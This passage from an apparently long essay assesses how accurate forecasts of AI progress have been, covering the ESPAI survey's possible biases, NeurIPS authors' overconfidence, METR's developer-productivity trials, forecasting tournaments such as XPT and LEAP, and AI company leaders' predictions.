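Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money also goes to respondents. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing participation bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

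This is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts shapes its results for money, but the people running the survey could influence it without a financial motive. People who already worry about extinction tend to ask about it, and asking repeatedly may make it seem a more serious possibility. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs are more varied than people assume, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct. That is somewhat reassuring about her fairness, but it doesn't show what effect the questions have.

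The order of the questions gives some protection against bias, because half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. The organisers also published a timing forecast of 2116 alongside one of 2047, and the later date would not help anyone who wanted to cause alarm.

A survey's sponsors and authors could also affect who replies. People who work on AI safety often know about the survey, and a few have written to check that their colleagues received invitations. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with various logos and affiliations, including Oxford, AI Impacts and MIRI, and saw no systematic difference in response. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

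Some people do decline surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Of the 12 who used it, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of current problems. Twelve responses are too few to show how common this is.

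This could affect the estimates of harm more than the timelines. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, as Dietterich may have done. About 58% of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If all 492 had answered and given less than 5%, that share would have fallen to about 49% and the median to just below 5%. But most of them probably left for more ordinary reasons, and many would have left before the third page, where extinction first came up.

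Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of such machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread a warning. The figures for people who had thought more are harder to use. Grace and colleagues report in one table that 71% of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, and in another that their median was 5%, which can't both be true of the same people answering the same question.

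## Experiments on how well researchers judge their own work

Nobody can yet score researchers' forecasts of AGI, but several teams have asked people to predict results that arrived within months, such as whether a conference would accept their paper.

### Authors and their own papers

In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS received 9,034 papers and accepted 25.8% of them. Four days after the deadline, the organisers began asking authors to estimate the chance that each of their papers would be accepted. The organisers told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median estimate across 9,907 answers was 70% (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022, *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*).

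The respondents weren't unusually successful, since only 27% of their answers concerned papers that NeurIPS later accepted. When authors estimated their chances at about 35% or less, their papers got in roughly as often as they expected. Above 35%, the estimates had no relation to the outcome, so a paper whose author gave it a 90% chance was no more likely to get in than one whose author gave it 50%.

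Unpredictable reviewing can explain why authors couldn't tell which papers would succeed, but not why they were so confident. In 2021, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. If each committee accepted 25.8% of these papers, both accepted about 14%. A paper accepted by one committee therefore had only about a 55% chance of being accepted by the other. The typical author estimated a 70% chance of acceptance without knowing any committee's decision.

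Reviewing experience didn't help much. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to review averaged a Brier score of 0.36, and those it had invited to oversee the reviewers averaged 0.33. Anyone who answered 50% for every paper would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

Authors were better at ranking their own papers against each other. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed in 32% of cases, almost as often as authors disagreed with the conference's decisions. This makes it doubtful that each paper has a definite quality that its authors know and reviewers miss.

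In 2023, 1,342 authors ranked their submissions to ICML, another large machine-learning conference. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compares these rankings with later citations, however, and concludes that they predict a paper's impact beyond what peer review does. Part of the reason could be that authors promote their favourite papers more.

The NeurIPS result is good evidence that AI researchers are too optimistic about their own work, because the authors were shown the conference's usual acceptance rate and still gave a figure three times as high. But the organisers got no answer for about 73% of author-paper pairs. Some authors may also have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, although the organisers promised confidentiality. The organisers also didn't ask authors about strangers' papers, which would have shown whether they overrated only their own.

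Like the planning fallacy, this result is more relevant to a founder who predicts that his company's approach will lead to AGI than to most people who answer surveys like ESPAI. Even so, it would be arbitrary to divide the founder's estimate by three because NeurIPS authors overestimated by that factor.

### Programmers and AI tools

A randomised trial by METR tested optimism about a tool rather than about a person's own product. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, mostly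 using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still thought AI had reduced their working time by 20%. METR had also described the trial to outside experts and asked them to predict the result.

| Who made the estimate | Estimated change in working time | Distance from the measured 19% increase |
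|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less | 43 points |
| Programmers, after the study | 20% less | 39 points |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 57 points |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 58 points |

The outside experts did worse than the programmers, even though they had no tasks of their own to finish and METR offered them at least $50 for a perfect forecast. Loyalty to AI is an unlikely reason, because the economists, who had less reason to want AI to look useful, made the same mistake as the machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. Both groups may have relied on earlier studies. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments on simpler, artificial tasks in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster.

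An outsider's forecast is therefore not always a good correction for an insider's optimism. In the planning-fallacy experiments the observers were too pessimistic, while here the outsiders were even more optimistic than the programmers, who knew the tasks and the code.

The programmers didn't notice the slowdown. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time.

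Like the students who predicted when they would finish their theses, the programmers were much better at relative judgements. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. AI also didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

The slowdown may be specific to people who know a large, complicated project extremely well. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. This possibility limits what the trial shows about AI tools, but it doesn't excuse the experts' forecasts, because METR had told them about the projects.

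Someone who overrates today's tools might also expect AI to speed up AI research sooner than it will, but the effect on a timeline could be small. Suppose AGI is ten years away without AI tools, and half of the remaining work is programming of this kind. A forecaster who thinks AI reduces programming time by 20% will expect AGI in 9 years, while one who knows that it adds 19% will expect it in about 11. Two years is a small error compared with the decades between answers to different versions of the ESPAI question. The example assumes that the tools never improve, which few forecasters believe.

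### What newer tools change

In August 2025 METR began a second trial of newer, better AI tools with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real time savings were probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI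 would have helped most.

The second trial makes the original forecasts seem more reasonable. If AI was saving the returning programmers about 18% of their time by late 2025, their forecast of 24% may have been premature by less than a year. This conclusion is weak because only ten programmers returned. The later result also doesn't make their belief that AI had saved them 20% in the first trial any more accurate, because that belief was about work they had already finished.

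People now report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work rather than its speed, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR expects speed gains to overstate gains in value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive chart of their data.

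METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, although METR notes that they could also be overcorrecting, or doing work that suits AI less well. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

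These checks are suggestive, but METR knows of only one study that has compared people's estimates with measurements of the same people, its own 2025 trial. The true size of the gains in 2026 is therefore unclear. This uncertainty also applies to the productivity figures that AI companies publish about their own staff.

### Choosing between research ideas

Researchers may also be wrong because results are hard to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this with other people's ideas, so the forecasters had nothing to gain. The 25 forecasters, all specialists in language processing, read descriptions of pairs of methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and judged which method in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of the 45 pairs.

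The specialists' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Counting only the most accurate specialist on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but that overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues picked these specialists using the same answers. An AI system scored 64.4%. It combined a search for older papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs.

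With only 45 pairs, these differences are uncertain. The majority vote got 22 right and the system got 29. A group whose true accuracy was 60% would get 22 or fewer about one time in twelve. The same system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so these 45 were harder than usual, and the specialists might have beaten chance on a more typical selection.

Individual specialists agreed with the majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected on average if five people each tossed a coin. The specialists' errors were therefore mostly random, although Wen and colleagues found one bias, a tendency to be misled by mathematically complex methods that didn't work.

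A forecast about a whole field can still be accurate despite this kind of scatter. Suppose researchers are trying 20 independent ideas, each with a 10% chance of solving some problem. Even if nobody can tell which idea will succeed, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. An AGI timeline depends more on how the ideas do overall than on any single idea. But real ideas often fail for the same reason, and nobody knows how many have to succeed before AGI is possible.

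People who predict badly may still know which questions they can answer. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. They were right only about 20% of the time overall, but 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% on those they considered least predictable. The NeurIPS authors, by contrast, were often very confident about papers that were no more likely than others to be accepted. This may be because they were judging their own work, which the experts weren't, but the questions in the two studies differ too much to tell.

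Reviewers can also be too optimistic about an idea before anyone has tried it. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared ratings of research ideas with ratings of the finished projects, and found that reviewers often assumed at first that a method would work. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the study's average effectiveness rating fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for ideas from language models, but only from 4.83 to 4.78 for ideas from people. If reviewers generally expected research to succeed, both averages should have fallen noticeably.

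AI models without special training did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' pairs in 2025, but newer models can predict the results of some experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, did so for 69%. The models could see the code and the current score, and no people took the test, so the study doesn't show whether researchers would do worse. Unlike the NeurIPS authors, the models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas.

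Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. This looks like a bias towards caution, but any imperfect forecaster will seem too cautious if we look only at results that turned out to be large. To test for bias, we should start from the predictions and ask what happened next. If *b* is the slope of the line that gives the average prediction for each result, and *R*² is the share of variance that predictions and results have in common, the slope of the line that gives the average result for each prediction is

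$$\frac{R^2}{b} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so its predictions were slightly too extreme rather than too cautious. It is also easy to conclude wrongly that experts' forecasts of AI progress are too cautious, because a list of the field's biggest surprises will show experts expecting too little whether or not they are biased.

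## Forecasts checked against what happened

Testing whether experts expect too little progress requires choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the contest in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

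### The 2022 tournament

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the other group. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages. The last row is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

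| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.2% on the experts' forecasts and 0.003% on the superforecasters', so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models. If they are counted as one result, they favour the experts by closer to 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the two groups' average forecasts.

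Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

Superforecasters and specialists both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air and specialists predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

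In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. We would see this pattern if specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field and AI happened to be a field where optimism was correct. The AI experts may still have known something useful, but six questions are too few to distinguish knowledge from luck. We also can't assume that specialists are always optimistic, because some energy specialists underestimated the fall in solar and wind costs.

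Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only nine of the AI experts gave a date for "advanced AI". To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult video game quickly. The experts' median date was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

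LEAP has a larger panel and more recent questions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd is one of the people he scores. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined LEAP that August.

METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. A model with a three-hour horizon is expected to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

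| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Result so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| The same | Todd | 23% | At least 33% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too low |
| The same | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too low |
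| The same | LEAP public | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Too low |
| The same | Todd | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Not yet known |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | Not yet known | Possibly too high |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | Too low |

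One of the clearest misses was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. LEAP's experts made their forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, had expected at least 60% by 2030.

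The test's small size makes the jump look more sudden than it was. A reader commented on the same post that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The best earlier models had solved one problem each, but three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives a higher result of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The experts' forecast of 14% was too low on either figure.

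FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with answers that a computer can check, has a different problem. Todd reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, but *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in between. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. Many of the errors may have been less serious, but some of the rise could still come from the corrections. Todd's forecast of 32% was too low even so, because the best score on the old version had already reached 40% a year early. He says that most other forecasters expected even less.

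The experts' forecast for the time horizon already looks nearly as bad. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would be right only if the horizon grew by just 10% in the rest of the year. At that pace, it would take almost five years to double, although it had just doubled in weeks.

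Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The tournament supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters, but the time-horizon forecasts don't, because the superforecasters' median was slightly higher than the experts'. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses.

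He is fairly candid about his own record. By his count, three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given and two were far too low. But he had a motive to conclude that progress was fast, because critics of his 2025 article had accused him of believing company hype. This motive matters more for his informal predictions, which he had to interpret before scoring them, than for the numbers he had submitted to LEAP.

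Even very aggressive forecasts could underestimate revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion by then, though he also estimates that events as a whole moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

### Forecasters who expected human-level AI soon

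Another survey shows how people with very early timelines did over a single year. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

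| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
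| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, though some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. Their forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was almost exactly right, while Todd, who forecast eight months later and for a date a year further off, said 32%. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, which helped them somewhat.

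They also expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached, partly because the survey's starting value was out of date. That value, $4.7 billion, used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion and closed roughly 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in a year, faster than these unusually bullish respondents expected.

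The survey respondents' early timelines don't seem to explain their good benchmark forecasts. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference could be chance.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the models' ability to act independently, and OpenAI raised both ratings. The median was only 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI raised that rating too. A model could reach the higher rating either by inventing new threats or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and many respondents had expected neither.

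### Researchers' dates for particular tasks

Unlike these groups, ESPAI's respondents are ordinary AI researchers, and they have made forecasts about individual tasks since 2016. Todd reports that in the December 2024 round, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion.

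OpenAI has claimed solutions to Navier–Stokes and hundreds of other open problems. When Todd wrote on 24 October, nobody had formally validated the Navier–Stokes solution, and he warned that validation could take several years. If the result holds up, the researchers' median date of 2054 was about 28 years too late. A reasonable forecast can have a median far from the outcome, so the chance the researchers gave to such an early success is a more useful measure. Assuming a constant chance per year, a median 29 years away implies about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. If the proof fails, the forecast remains open, although few people would now choose 2054.

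LEAP's experts were also surprised, but their forecast was closer. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. If we again assume that the chance is constant from year to year, their 50% date would be around 2037. Their question was also easier to satisfy, because substantial help from AI would count. Todd himself had given a solution by December 2027 only a 7% chance. He had thought AI might be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving hard problems with known answers.

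By contrast, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later between 2016 and 2023. For some tasks, this is probably strong evidence that researchers in 2016 expected too much, but part of the change comes from how the survey works.

The organisers of the 2023 survey kept every task from 2016, including any they thought AI could already do, and asked respondents how many years away each one was from being feasible. Suppose researchers in 2016 had predicted that AI would manage a task in 2021, and it did so in 2020. Respondents in 2023 could not give a date before 2023, so the forecast would move at least two years later, even though the original was already a year too late. The 15 forecasts that moved later therefore can't all be counted as having been too early.

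Truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople are better examples. Machines still haven't taken over their jobs, and by 2023 the forecast dates for all three had also moved later. The 2016 forecast for truck drivers was 2027, which hasn't arrived, but researchers had lost confidence in that date by then.

Folding laundry is harder to score. In 2023 researchers gave it at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, but "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, take less than a year to build a system that does it. A robot that folds shirts in a video may not meet this definition, and even if shops don't sell such a robot, a lab might still be able to build one. The same definition makes many of the survey's 39 tasks difficult to check. Mathematical proofs are easier, because experts can eventually agree whether a proof is correct.

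Forecast dates for language and coding tasks have moved earlier. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by about 2030, less than half the wait predicted a year before. They also expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers about 25 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had. Changes for most tasks were much smaller. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

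The researchers' mistakes seem to depend on the type of task. They underestimated progress in mathematics and apparently overestimated it in driving. Moving all their forecast dates earlier, or all of them later, would make some less accurate.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

The simplest explanation is that progress sped up and forecasters expected it to slow down again. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to its earlier pace, and he often forecast something halfway between.

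Suppose an ability doubled every eight months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. Over the next 16 months, it would grow by a factor of 4 on the old trend and 16 on the new one. A forecaster who averages the two growth rates would predict a factor of 8, which is half the actual growth if the new trend continues and twice the actual growth if the old one returns. Her forecast is sensible if she thinks the two trends are equally likely, even if the new trend then continues.

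This kind of caution often works. Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions, where expecting little change is a good habit, but the same habit may have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

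The other common mistake concerns the shape of benchmark scores. When models improve steadily, their scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly from near zero, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. If *p* is the share of problems solved, a simple version of the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + rt$$

where *r* is the rate of improvement. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. The same improvement would take a score from 10% to 18%, or from 40% to 58%. Someone who expects another two points every six months will think it takes 12 years to get from 2% to 50%, but on the curve it takes less than three.

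Todd made this mistake in his early forecasts and says he had corrected it by the end of 2025. The curve can also lead people to expect too much. Some of the AI Digest forecasters argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon approach 90%, but the score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

On Cybench, some forecasters reasoned only that the problems looked hard, without extending the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

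Simple extrapolation would sometimes have been enough for an accurate forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated AI models' accuracy as forecasters. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they had probably caught up by July 2026. The comparison is uncertain because the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since.

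None of these explanations depends on working in AI. The public and the superforecasters mostly have no AI career to protect, but they also underestimated progress, often by more than the experts did. Motives such as money or pride in one's work are therefore poor explanations for the underestimates. Fear of being accused of hype could have made the experts more cautious, but it can't be the main reason the other groups were cautious.

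### Limits of the record

Most of the scored questions are about benchmarks, which tend to use tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI may improve fastest on these tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes this distinction for software engineering (SWE), where its author expects much stronger performance on large tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. He treats the progress as important evidence, and has raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

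Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The AI Digest forecasters expected public concern about technology to grow roughly seven to nine times as much as it did. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can therefore accept that she underestimated progress on benchmarks and argue that they don't measure what matters. Revenue is an exception that weakens her argument, since companies presumably pay for AI because they find it useful.

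The errors are also not all independent. A new generation of models can beat forecasts on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon at once, just as one change in the energy sector may have upset several cost forecasts. Forecasters underestimated progress in two successive periods, first from 2022 to 2025 and then in LEAP, and this is stronger evidence of bias because random errors shouldn't keep going in the same direction, though two periods are not many. The Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's results in September 2025, so by December LEAP's experts had public evidence that similar forecasters had been too cautious.

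Scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates how often they underestimate progress. A forecast of the highest score or longest horizon by the end of 2026 can be proved too low in May, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Similarly, a prediction that AI won't do something can be proved wrong early but not right. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions for the year in mid-August, including one that AI wouldn't be able to play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old. That prediction had apparently failed by June, after a Claude model finished one of the games in about 50 hours. If AI had made no progress on such games, the prediction couldn't have been confirmed until the end of December. Several rows in the LEAP table have this problem. The results are more balanced in the AI Digest survey, where every forecast had reached its deadline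 and three were too low, two too high and two about right.

Short-range accuracy also provides little evidence about who is right on AGI or its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Long-range views are hard to test partly because people don't have one settled view. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in a survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The second question required AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy just as much, so the two answers may be consistent, but the gap resembles the one between ESPAI's two questions about human-level AI.

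The tournament's next group of questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Only five AI experts answered that question, and they put the chance at 9%, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

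## Forecasts by AI company leaders and staff

The heads of AI companies might predict that AI advances will come early because they profit from such predictions or because they see new systems before the public does. Todd found their recent forecasts a little too optimistic and estimates that things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

### Six forecasts

| Forecaster | Forecast | When he made it | Result by early December 2026 |
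|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 | Undecided |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | January 2025 | Probably missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Late 2024 | Missed |
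| Elon Musk, Tesla | Fully self-driving cars within about a year | Almost every year from 2015 to 2025 | Missed repeatedly |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in five to ten years | 2025 | Undecided |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, counts the forecasts about code, agents and AI smarter than any human as misses. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 came true, and no company leader had made that one. But the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", and cautious predictions rarely attract much attention, so its sample probably makes leaders look like worse forecasters than they are.

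In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that a year from then AI "may" be writing practically all code, though people who quote this often leave out the "may".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked Amodei's forecast seven months after he made it. It considered only code at Anthropic, the interpretation most favorable to him. Its author estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that staff merged into shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. He expected the company as a whole to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the forecast. That is two to three times the middle of Amodei's range and near the slow end of Todd's.

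One miss of this kind doesn't show much. If Amodei thought the event was as likely to happen before four and a half months as after, he was giving it roughly a 65% chance within six months, and so a 35% chance of missing that deadline. Redwood's author had expected a miss, and thinks he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. A bit is a doubling of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so someone who had put the chance of a miss at 75% would have won by

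$$\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.35} \approx 1.1 \text{ bits}$$

Amodei's later statements are harder to defend. In an autumn 2025 interview, he said his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he replied "on many teams", but many news articles repeated the stronger claim. An Anthropic employee also told a conference that the figure was 90%, which Redwood's author considers plainly false. Both Amodei and the employee were describing the present, and few people were better placed to know the figure.

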